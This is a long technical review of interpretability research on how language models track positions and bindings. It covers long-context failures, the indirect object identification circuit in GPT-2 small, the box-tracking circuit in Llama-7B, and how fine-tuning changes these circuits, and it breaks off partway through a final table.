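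Some newer models still have trouble with material in the middle of a long context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a mathematics problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens of other material. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. A second copy in the middle was less reliable, raising Kimi K2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving a Qwen model at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, even a copy at the end left two of the four models tested 10 to 12 points short. The models had to find and solve a whole problem, so these failures may be unrelated to binding.

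Training can reduce the effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that, in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, Hunyuan-A13B was worst at retrieving a fact placed 30–80% of the way through. Further training on long texts improved its retrieval from the middle. It would be useful to know whether such training makes the positional pointer more precise or strengthens the other pointers.

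### Models that rely less on order

The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all use rotary position embeddings in every layer. In many newer models, some layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the layers that attend to the whole text may use a modified rotary embedding or none at all. Enouen and Galhotra applied the same patching test, again with 20 groups, to 13 standard models and nine of these hybrids.

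Of the three mechanisms, position accounted for the most outcomes in every standard model, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism accounted for the most in every hybrid. The table gives the percentages for the models at each extreme and the two closest to the boundary.

| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other group | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Standard | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
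| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

The two kinds of model do not overlap, but Llama-3.1-8B and Command R7B are nearly the same. Even among the standard models, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together outweighed position in nine of the 13. But these figures probably understate the role of position. If the near misses in *Mixing Mechanisms* are typical, many answers in the "other group" column come from an imprecise representation of order.

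The models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the use of order. Removing the rotary embedding from the remaining layers as well cut the positional share on a box task from 17.6% to 10.0% and raised the lexical share from 56.6% to 68.6%. The accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while that of a probe for the object bound to each box stayed at about 99%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that layers restricted to nearby tokens have difficulty building an order that is consistent over the whole list.

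The hybrid design had mixed effects on retrieval. With texts of 16,000 tokens, it raised the small model's score from 35.0% to 80.8% on a task that requires retrieving several values stored under one key. But it lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 57.4% when the model had to choose between four keys that shared two of their four words. A model that relies on names should make more errors when the names are similar, so the drop fits a shift from retrieval by order to lexical retrieval.

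The training data may also matter. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that in a task about coloured shapes, text-only models passed on an item's position in the text, while models also trained on images passed on its colour or shape.

### Which heads use each pointer

Like the patch that produced "beer", these patches replace the whole vector at the last token, so they can't identify the heads responsible or show that each of the three kinds of information enters a head through its query. For example, an MLP could combine the order and the name into a new signal before any head reads them.

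Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence for two of the three. They looked for a lexical match as well as the order in the nine heads they studied in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the key at the correct box with the key at the same box in a copy of the text where another object replaced the queried one. The order was the same in both texts, so the difference between the keys isolated the object's identity. The identity usually took up nine or ten dimensions, far more than the order did.

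Swapping the lexical part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, as swapping the order part had. Swapping both parts moved most of it. The same heads can therefore use an item's order and the name bound to it together.

Lee and colleagues also divided each query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder. Because the attention score is linear in the query, the score for a box with key $k$ divides in the same way:

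$$q^\top k = q_{\text{order}}^\top k + q_{\text{lex}}^\top k + q_{\text{rest}}^\top k$$

In the example shown, the lexical part contributed more to the head's score than the order part did, although this may be because the lexical part has more dimensions. The order part also gave some of its score to a wrong box, and some of the total score came from the remainder.

These experiments did not test the reflexive mechanism. Their questions name an object and ask for its box, and the box comes after the object in the list, so a lexical pointer is enough to answer them. A researcher could find the heads that use a reflexive pointer by asking the model what is in a given box and then editing the queries and keys separately.

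## Comparison with the inhibition signal in indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues had earlier found four heads in a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, that write a partly positional signal at the last token, and traced this signal into the queries of later heads. In their account, this inhibition signal directs the later heads' attention away from an item, whereas a box pointer directs attention towards one.

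### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a text that names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured this preference by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, which averaged 3.56.

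A model can find the answer by detecting which name occurs twice and choosing the other. In GPT-2 small, two groups of heads detect the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. The four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), in layers 7 and 8, then write the result to the final "to" as the inhibition signal. On average, they give 51% of their attention to the second "John".

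The name movers, in layers 9 and 10, are also active at the final "to". They attend to names, with 59% of their attention on "Mary", and copy them to the output. Wang and colleagues used path patching to replace the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with one from sentences about three unrelated people. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore influence the name movers through Q-composition, as the Position Transmitters influence the Value Fetchers.

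### Separating the position from the name

The signal could identify the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names changes where the repeated name first occurs but keeps the name the same. Putting random names in the same positions changes only the name. Making Mary the giver of the drink instead of John changes both.

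The table shows the logit difference after each replacement. A negative number means that the model prefers "John".

| Repeated name in the altered sentence | Same position | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone reverses the model's preference, while changing the name alone only halves it. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum describes all six results:

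$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". The average error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference. All six measurements are above the formula's predictions, by 0.28 on average, so something other than these two signals probably gives "Mary" a small advantage.

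The information from the earlier heads is almost entirely positional. Changing the position in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect.

"Position" is ambiguous here too. Replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference at 3.57, so the signal does not depend on the absolute token index. Wang and colleagues expect it to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. But their templates always introduce the names side by side, as in "Mary and John", so this distance changes whenever their order does. So their experiments do not show whether the signal contains an ordering ID.

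### The two signals side by side

The inhibition signal and the box pointer are similar in where attention heads write them, where later heads read them and how the model computes them.

| | Inhibition signal, GPT-2 small | Box pointer, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written at | Final "to" | Final "the" |
| Written by | 4 S-inhibition heads | 7 Position Transmitters |
| Read through | Queries of the name movers | Queries of the Value Fetchers |
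| Content | Position of the repeated name, and the name itself | Place of the box in the list |
| Computed from | A match between the two mentions of "John" | Probably a match between the two mentions of the box label |
| Reaches the writing heads through | Their values | Their values |
| Effect | Less attention to the repeated name | More attention to the object stored with the repeated label |

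Wang and colleagues describe their heads as using "pointers", meaning that the heads pass on the location of a piece of information instead of copying the information. The correspondence between the earlier stages is inferred from comparing the two published circuits. It is fairly loose because the circuits come from different models and the box study did not establish how its heads find the matching label.

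The two tasks also differ in whether the address has to link two words. In the box task, the label "B" has to lead to a different word, "cup", so the model needs some record that the two belong together. The name task doesn't need this binding, because the name mover copies the same word whose position matters. Wang and colleagues did not test the name movers' keys. They reasoned that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. But the key can still contain the name's position, and a positional signal in the query needs such information in the key to match.

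### Why two names cannot separate "avoid" from "fetch"

Softmax depends only on the differences between attention scores. Suppose a head gives two names equal scores. Subtracting 3 from the first score or adding 3 to the second creates the same difference, so the weights are 0.05 and 0.95 either way. A signal to avoid the first name therefore has the same effect on the weights as a signal to fetch the second.

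With three candidates, the two instructions have different effects.

| Change to equal scores | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 from the first | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Add 3 to the second | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

If seven candidates start with equal scores, adding 3 to one score gives that item an attention weight of 0.77, while subtracting 3 from one score leaves the other six with about 0.165 each. To single out one box by inhibition, the model would have to lower the scores of all six others. The code for "avoid the fourth" could be just as detailed as the code for "fetch the fourth", since each specifies one place out of seven, but avoiding the fourth leaves six possible answers. A pointer in the seven-box task must therefore carry more information about the answer's location than a signal that inhibits one item.

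"Avoid" is the more natural description of the signal in GPT-2 small, because the heads that compute it attend to the mentions of "John". However, the name movers' query matrix could turn "the repeated name came second" into a query for the first name. Comparing each name's attention score with that of a neutral token, such as the start-of-text marker, could help distinguish inhibition from fetching. Inhibition should lower the score of "John" relative to the marker, while fetching should raise the score of "Mary". This test would work only if the signal did not affect the marker's score.

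Other experiments with two items have the same limitation. Li and Webb switched their networks' answers by subtracting the average vector for one binding ID at the queried entity and adding the average vector for the other. With only two pairs, moving away from one ID would give the same answer as moving towards the other.

A rule of avoiding repeated names becomes ambiguous when the correct name is repeated too. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23 and GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (3.64, with "John" preferred 0.4% of the time). The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", so they probably sent conflicting signals. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) goes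 further with prompts that mention Mary three times and John twice, so a model that simply suppressed the most repeated name would answer "John".

GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in about 77% of the sentences that repeated both names, so the rule does not fully describe the model's behavior. The rule would fail completely on the box task, where the repeated label belongs to the item the model must output.

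### A direction that selects the first or second name

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) isolated the positional part of the signal more directly. They used singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's output–value matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. In each head, one component aligned much better than the others with a name mover's query–key matrix. Deleting that component usually reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%, but had little effect in one of the four heads.

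They then replaced a head's output with a vector along its main direction and varied the vector's size and sign, using 100 sentences with the correct name first and 100 with it second. In one head, one sign made the name mover avoid the first name and the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The vector came from the model's weights and contained no information from the sentence, so its effect must have depended on position and not on the names.

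Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model can represent pointers, or store bindings in the keys of earlier tokens that act as an indexed list. This links the inhibition signal to the box pointer more explicitly than Wang and colleagues did. However, the experiment changed only the signal, not the keys. It also used only two names, so moving along the direction could equally mean avoiding one name or fetching the other.

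They also found that moving through a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations selects items in longer lists by their position. As a list grows, its items crowd this subspace and the model has more trouble recalling the right one. Changing the model's activations or weights based on this account often raised accuracy on their list-recall task by more than 20%. The mechanism therefore seems to extend beyond a choice between two names. The crowding also resembles the blurring of middle positions in the longer lists of *Mixing Mechanisms*, though the models and tasks differ.

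### The coloured-objects task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared indirect object identification with a task that requires binding in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Each prompt gives a worked example, then lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

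Path patching revealed similar circuits for the two tasks in this model. In both, duplicate token and induction heads match a repeated word to its earlier mention, and mover heads copy the answer at the end. The circuits differ mainly in which heads change the movers' queries. The name task uses three inhibition heads for this, while the coloured-objects task uses three content gatherers. The content gatherers attend from the last token to the object named in the question, and their output determines which colour the movers copy. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what a random choice among three colours would give.

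Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads for each task and found that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The other seven were the three content gatherers, the three inhibition heads and a negative mover, which lowers the score of the word it attends to. The name circuit overlapped much less with the circuits for two unrelated tasks. It contained a quarter of the heads and MLPs in the circuit for recalling capital cities and a sixth of those in the circuit for choosing a later year. The 78% figure depends on the cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

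The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads still had similar functions, so a larger model may use different heads to do the same job.

The inhibition heads were active in the coloured-objects task but did not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, with half their attention on each.

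| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The full intervention caused no new mistakes. The movers attended less to the wrong colours and slightly more to the right one, as expected from the name circuit. The movers can therefore use an inhibition signal in a task where the model doesn't normally produce a useful one. This is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and movers is reusable.

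However, the experimenters had to specify which colours were wrong, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the model could identify them without help. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about the queried object reaches the last token too late for the inhibition heads to use. The experiment also does not distinguish avoiding the wrong colours from fetching the right one, even with three candidates, because ruling out two colours leaves only one.

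The results provide little evidence about ordering IDs, because a head forced to attend to "black" could pass on the word, its place in the list or both. The content gatherers could likewise carry the word "pencil" or the pencil's place. Merullo and colleagues changed only which object the question asked about, which changes both the word and the place. Separating the two would require a position test like the one for the box task, with different objects and colours in the two lists.

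The coloured-objects circuit nevertheless looks more like the box circuit than the name circuit does. Like the Position Transmitters, its content gatherers are active at the last token, attend to a repeated word in the question and direct later heads to the item that goes with it. This comparison depends on the group labels, which may be less reliable for coloured objects. Haklay and colleagues' silhouette score for the published groups is 0.02 for the coloured-objects circuit, 0.21 for the name circuit in GPT-2 small and 0.17 for the box circuit.

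### Locating the signals as variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of signal in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Each method has to find the part of a model's activations that corresponds to a variable in a proposed algorithm. For the name task, the variables are the position and identity of the repeated name. When they repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on new sentences, they got similar weights, 2.005 for position and 0.768 for the name. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the variable is an ordering ID that records the right option's place. The model then uses this ID to fetch the option's letter.

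The benchmark scores the name task by squared error in the predicted logit difference, so lower is better. It scores the multiple-choice task by interchange intervention accuracy, using only questions the model answers correctly. The table compares a subspace trained by distributed alignment search with untransformed vectors, which are the complete outputs of selected heads for the name task and the complete residual stream for the multiple-choice task. The multiple-choice scores are for the best layer.

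| Variable | Model | Trained subspace | Complete vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the repeated name | GPT-2 small | 2.20 (error) | 2.45 (error) |
| The repeated name | GPT-2 small | 2.08 (error) | 2.82 (error) |
| Place of the right option | Gemma-2-2B | 93% | 77% |
| Place of the right option | Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 68% |
| Place of the right option | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 99% |

The error for the name is slightly smaller than the error for position, but larger relative to the size of the effect. Reversing the position should change the logit difference by about 4.0, and a squared error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5. Reversing the name should change it by only about 1.5, so a typical error of 1.4 is almost as large as the effect. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the proposed algorithm predicts the same logit difference for every sentence in a given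 condition.

The best complete-vector result for position used three of the four S-inhibition heads and left the fourth for the name. Mueller and colleagues take this as broad evidence that the position and name signals are separable, at least partly by head.

The multiple-choice results support a positional pointer in three models. In Gemma and Llama, replacing the whole vector works less well than replacing only the trained subspace, possibly because the whole vector can also carry the answer letter. But the subspace's advantage in these two models is open to the objection about dormant pathways. That objection matters little for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where replacing the whole vector works almost as well.

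These scores cannot show which signal is easier to locate, because they use different measures, models and tasks. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so Mueller and colleagues could not look for the ordering ID there. They looked for the inhibition signal only in GPT-2 small, although the other models can also do the name task.

### Testing both tasks in one model

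In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) came closer to a direct comparison by extracting circuits for the name task and a box task from the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Circuits extracted for one task did much worse on the other.

This is evidence against a fully shared circuit but not against a shared signal, because the models might find the repeated word in different ways and still encode "second" in the same directions. A single circuit that handles both names and boxes would not show that the two tasks share a mechanism, either. When Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an even mixture of two tasks, the result combined parts of the separate circuits and was about as faithful to both tasks as those circuits were.

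Circuits also differed within each task. Rai and colleagues made 21 comparisons between versions of the name task, including some between a version with two people and one with three. Each circuit worked well on the other version in only three of these comparisons. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If only the pointer's content changed between positions, we would expect the same circuit to handle both. However, a circuit found using only questions about the first item could leave out components that matter for the others.

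An experiment that exchanges the signals between the two tasks is missing. A researcher could run one model on sentences with three names, one of them repeated, and on lists of three boxes. Each sentence would have two acceptable answers, so avoiding the repeated name should leave the other two about equally likely. The researcher would first find the positional signal at the last token in each task and check that it works when transplanted between prompts of the same kind. They would then average out the pointer in a box prompt, so that the three objects start out roughly equally likely, and insert the signal from a sentence whose second name is repeated.

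| If the box heads treat the signal as | Expected attention to the objects |
|---|---|
| "Fetch the second" | More to the second object |
| "Avoid the second" | Less to the second object and more to the other two |
| Unrelated to their own pointer | No consistent change |

Transplanting a box pointer into the name sentence would test the other direction. Either transplant should go directly into the queries of the name movers or Value Fetchers, to rule out other routes. More candidates would make the test harder, but order becomes less precise in the middle of longer lists, so three to five is probably sensible.

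A change in the second row would suggest that the two tasks encode position in the same way, and that the signal also specifies whether to avoid or fetch the item there. No change would be harder to interpret, because the results on belief stories suggest that a model can encode its pointers differently even in similar tasks. The comparison could also include the tag that marks an object as removed from a box, which is another suppression signal, though its main content does not seem to be positional.

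Small open models are accurate enough for a version of this experiment. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 99% of the name sentences and all of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The model would still need testing on sentences with three names and on tasks with boxes.

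## Whether fine-tuning strengthens the signal

Llama-7B names the right object in 66% of seven-box prompts. Two versions of the model that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on arithmetic get 82% right, even though the added data had nothing to do with boxes. Prakash and colleagues traced the box circuit to explain this gain and concluded that fine-tuning enhances a mechanism the model already has.

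That conclusion combines four claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

- The tuned models use the same heads as the base model.
- Those heads do the same job.
- The positional signal is stronger.
- The stronger signal causes the higher accuracy.

The study compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned models. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on chatbot conversations shared by users, and Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B on the same problems but updated all the weights, to check whether the results depended on LoRA.

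### Whether the tuned models use the same heads

Prakash and colleagues first kept the 72 heads of the Llama-7B circuit and mean-ablated all other heads in each tuned model. They then repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, found a circuit of 175 heads in each, and ran those circuits in all four models. The table shows accuracy on 500 prompts.

| Heads left active | Llama-7B | Vicuna | Goat | FLoat |
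|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama-7B's 72 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat's 175 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat's 175 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Random circuits of the same sizes scored at most 0.02, so the tuned models still depend on many of the original heads. Vicuna adds little evidence about fine-tuning because it shows no clear gain over Llama-7B. In every row, their accuracies differ by at most about two percentage points, which is roughly the standard error of each accuracy with 500 prompts.

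Goat's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.82, a gain of 0.16. With only the original 72 heads active, it rose to 0.73, a gain of 0.07. These shared heads therefore account for 7 of the 16 added points, or 44%. In FLoat they account for 6 of 16. The faithfulness scores, which divide the shared circuit's accuracy by the full model's, make the circuit look more important. Goat's score is 0.73/0.82 = 0.89, but it would have been 0.66/0.82 = 0.80 even if the circuit had not improved.

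Goat's own circuit keeps 54 of the 72 heads in their original groups: 27 of the 40 Value Fetchers, six of the seven Position Transmitters, 16 of the 20 Position Detectors and all five Structure Readers. FLoat's also keeps 54, including all seven Position Transmitters. Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. That description fits the Position Transmitters but somewhat overstates the overlap for the Value Fetchers, about a third of which leave the group. Five of the 13 that leave it in Goat become Position Transmitters, so the boundary between the two groups isn't fixed.

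They also infer that fine-tuning inserted new heads into the circuit. Some of the difference in circuit size probably comes from the search itself, because they kept 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model before pruning. Keeping 200 heads in Llama-7B might have produced a larger circuit there too.

The result for Goat's circuit in untuned Llama-7B supports this suspicion. The circuit scores 0.77, 11 points above both the full model and the original circuit, so many of the extra heads must have been useful before any arithmetic training. The result also suggests that heads outside the circuit may interfere with the answer in Llama-7B, in which case fine-tuning could raise accuracy by suppressing them, without improving the pointer. In Goat, removing the same outside heads no longer helps (0.81 against 0.82).

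FLoat fits this explanation less well, because its circuit reaches only 0.69 accuracy in Llama-7B. When the circuit is held fixed, fine-tuning raises accuracy by 13 points for FLoat's circuit (to 0.82) but by only 4 for Goat's (0.77 to 0.81). The share of the gain that occurs inside "the circuit" therefore depends heavily on which heads the circuit includes.

### Whether the heads do the same job

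The search in Goat found four groups at the same tokens as in Llama-7B, in similar layers and with the same kinds of links between them. The Position Transmitters still affect the Value Fetchers through their queries. This is good evidence that the pointer's route survives fine-tuning.

Prakash and colleagues repeated the object and position tests in the tuned models, using the heads that had responded to those tests in Llama-7B. Each group of heads kept its main role. The Value Fetchers scored higher on the object test in the tuned models, by 20% in Goat. The Position Transmitters and Position Detectors scored higher on the position test in FLoat, but about the same in Goat and Vicuna as in Llama-7B.

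The improvement on the object test is hard to interpret. The test copies the Value Fetchers' output from an alternate run and counts how often the model then outputs that run's object. The score rises if the alternate run finds the right object more often, which can happen when the Value Fetchers work exactly as before but receive a better pointer.

The position test has a similar problem because its score depends on both the order that the heads send and how well later heads use it. Either could explain FLoat's higher score. Goat's signal could also be stronger despite its flat score, because the test replaced the output of only five Position Transmitters, and other heads that still sent the original order could have hidden an improvement in those five. Still, Goat and FLoat both reach 0.82 on the task, so the gain evidently does not require a higher score on this test.

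The roles of the added heads are less certain. Prakash and colleagues trained new masks on the larger circuits and concluded that the added heads perform exactly the same functions as the original ones.

| Group | Test | Llama-7B | Goat | FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | Object | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Position Transmitters | Position | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| Position Detectors | Position | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

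About half of the Position Transmitters in the tuned models did not respond to the position test. They may carry the order weakly or do something else. The Structure Readers, which grew from five heads to 39 in Goat and 38 in FLoat, have no established function in any of the models.

Removing whole groups of heads shows more clearly where the tuned models have spare capacity. Without its 28 Position Transmitters, Goat falls from 0.82 to 0.13, which is about chance. Without its 68 Value Fetchers, it still scores 0.41, and FLoat scores 0.51. Llama-7B scores only 0.19 with 40 Value Fetchers removed. The tuned models seem to have more ways of fetching the object but still depend on the heads that transmit positional information.

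### Patching from one model into another

A higher score on the task could come from changes to different parts of the model. In the earlier toy example, the query (0,1) gave "clock" 73% of the attention and "apple" 27%. Doubling the query to (0,2) raises the share for "clock" to 88%. Fine-tuning could double the query by doubling either the pointer that an earlier head writes or the weights in $W_Q$ that read it. It could also double the keys instead. All three changes would produce the same attention weights and answers.

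Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, can distinguish some of these changes. It moves an activation between two models given the same prompt, rather than between two prompts in one model as ordinary patching does. The researcher runs the tuned model on a prompt, saves the outputs of certain heads, and runs the base model on the same prompt with those outputs in place of its own. If the base model becomes more accurate, the tuned heads' outputs must be more useful than the ones they replaced, and in a form that the base model's later layers can use.

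The method could easily have failed, because the two models might have encoded the same information in different directions. It is more likely to work between a base model and its fine-tuned version than between two unrelated models, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

For the toy head, the patches would give these shares of attention to "clock", or of "clock" in the output:

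| What fine-tuning doubled | Tuned model | Base model with the tuned pointer | Base model with the tuned head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pointer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The weights that read it | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| The keys in the list | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Patching the output of the head that fetches the word recovers the whole improvement in every row, so it cannot show where the improvement came from. Patching the pointer helps only if the pointer itself has changed.

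Prakash and colleagues applied both patches from Goat and FLoat to Llama-7B, using the heads in each group that had responded to that group's main test. Patching the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the tuned models. They take this to mean that the tuned Value Fetchers write an enhanced representation of the correct object. That may be true, but those outputs already contain the answer. If Goat outputs "cup" and Llama-7B does not, copying over the Value Fetcher output that contains "cup" will correct Llama-7B, regardless of why Goat got the answer right.

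Patching the Position Transmitters' outputs also raised Llama-7B's accuracy above 0.66, by a smaller but substantial amount. This is the direct evidence about the pointer, because Llama-7B's Value Fetchers retrieved the correct object more often when they received the tuned signal, even though their weights and the keys in the list were unchanged. Prakash and colleagues describe the tuned heads as transmitting "augmented positional information".

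Some of Goat's Position Transmitters were Value Fetchers in Llama-7B, so their outputs might contain the word as well as its position. This probably does not explain the result, because the position test should have excluded heads that mainly carry the word, and only one head in FLoat changed groups this way. The patch also covered 15 heads from Goat and 13 from FLoat, more than the whole group contains in Llama-7B's circuit. The better signal may therefore come partly from heads that contributed little in the base model.

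Fine-tuning could make the signal larger, make it separate neighbouring positions better, or make it point to the wrong position less often. Any of these changes would raise accuracy in this experiment. Comparing the two models' pointers for each of the seven positions would help distinguish these possibilities.

The result supports the claim that a better pointer causes some of the higher accuracy. The smaller gain suggests that other changes matter too, such as better addresses in the list or Value Fetchers that read the pointer better. A patch in the opposite direction, from Llama-7B's Position Transmitters into Goat, would test whether Goat's higher accuracy depends on the better pointer. Patching the signal only into the Value Fetchers' queries, and separately patching the keys at the listed objects, would show how much each side of the match contributes.

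### Fine-tuning on the task itself

The inhibition signal in GPT-2 small provides a comparison where the training data matches the task. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the model on 6,360 indirect object identification sentences and searched for the circuit again at several points. The table shows the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, and how much of it came from heads outside the original circuit.

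| Passes through the data | Full model | From added heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.41 |

The untuned model's logit difference was about 3.55. Nearly all of the increase came from heads already in the circuit, whereas in Goat the original heads yield less than half of the gain. The two measures are not equivalent, however. GPT-2 small already preferred the right name more than 99% of the time, so most of its increase is extra confidence rather than accuracy.

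Chhabra and colleagues also patched between models, but they copied attention patterns instead of head outputs. Copying the tuned model's patterns into the original model, one head at a time, improved the performance of the heads in the circuit. In one name mover, attention to the repeated name fell clearly after tuning. Copying patterns avoids the main problem with the Value Fetcher patch, because a pattern cannot carry the answer. But a name mover's pattern depends on its own weights as well as on the inhibition signal, so the experiment does not show that the signal became stronger.

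When Chhabra and colleagues instead trained the model to output the repeated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after five passes. The name movers began to copy the repeated name, and removing the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference. When they trained it to output a random name, the S-inhibition heads began to steer attention away from both names in the sentence. Retraining on the correct sentences restored a circuit much like the original. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen a positional signal, change what it does or leave it almost unused, depending on the training data.

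In models that other people had fine-tuned on general data, the logit difference was 5.39 after training on instructions, 4.5 after training on mathematical text and 3.46 after training on Wikipedia text. The increase with mathematical text somewhat resembles the gain in Goat, though the model and task were different.

### When the base model starts out poor at the task

Llama-7B and GPT-2 small could both do their tasks reasonably well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that fine-tuning could therefore be expected to build on existing circuits. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples, on which the base models had low accuracy. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two larger models and extracted a circuit at each of several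 checkpoints.

Their method scores the edges between components and keeps the top 5%. To measure how much a circuit changed over $n$ steps between checkpoints, they calculated

$$\text{average change per step} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

Here $c_t$ counts the nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit at step $t$, and $N$ is the number in the first circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers.

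The pointer signal passes along an edge, the connection between Position Transmitter and Value Fetcher heads. Fine-tuning could change these connections while leaving the same heads in the circuit. The comparison of 72 and 175 heads covers only nodes, so it would not reveal such a change.

The factor of two to three is partly due to how the method counts changes, though. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so a head could lose nine of its ten edges and still count as unchanged. Circuits with different edges can also perform the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with their copying task. The training results are better evidence that the changes matter. Giving more trainable parameters to the layers whose edges changed most raised accuracy by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

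The two sets of results are compatible, because fine-tuning may only need to make the signal between existing heads clearer when a model can already find the right box, but may need to form new connections when a model cannot yet calculate a least common multiple. Wang and colleagues did not study binding, so it remains open whether a model that does poorly on the box task would learn it by strengthening a weak pointer or by connecting its heads differently.

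### Arithmetic training and code training

The gain from fine-tuning on arithmetic also seems to depend on the form of the prompt. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* retested FLoat on the original box task, with two worked examples and operations that change the boxes' contents.

| Operations on the box in question | Llama-7B | FLoat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.93% | 89.33% |
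| One or more | 4.34% | 5.85% |

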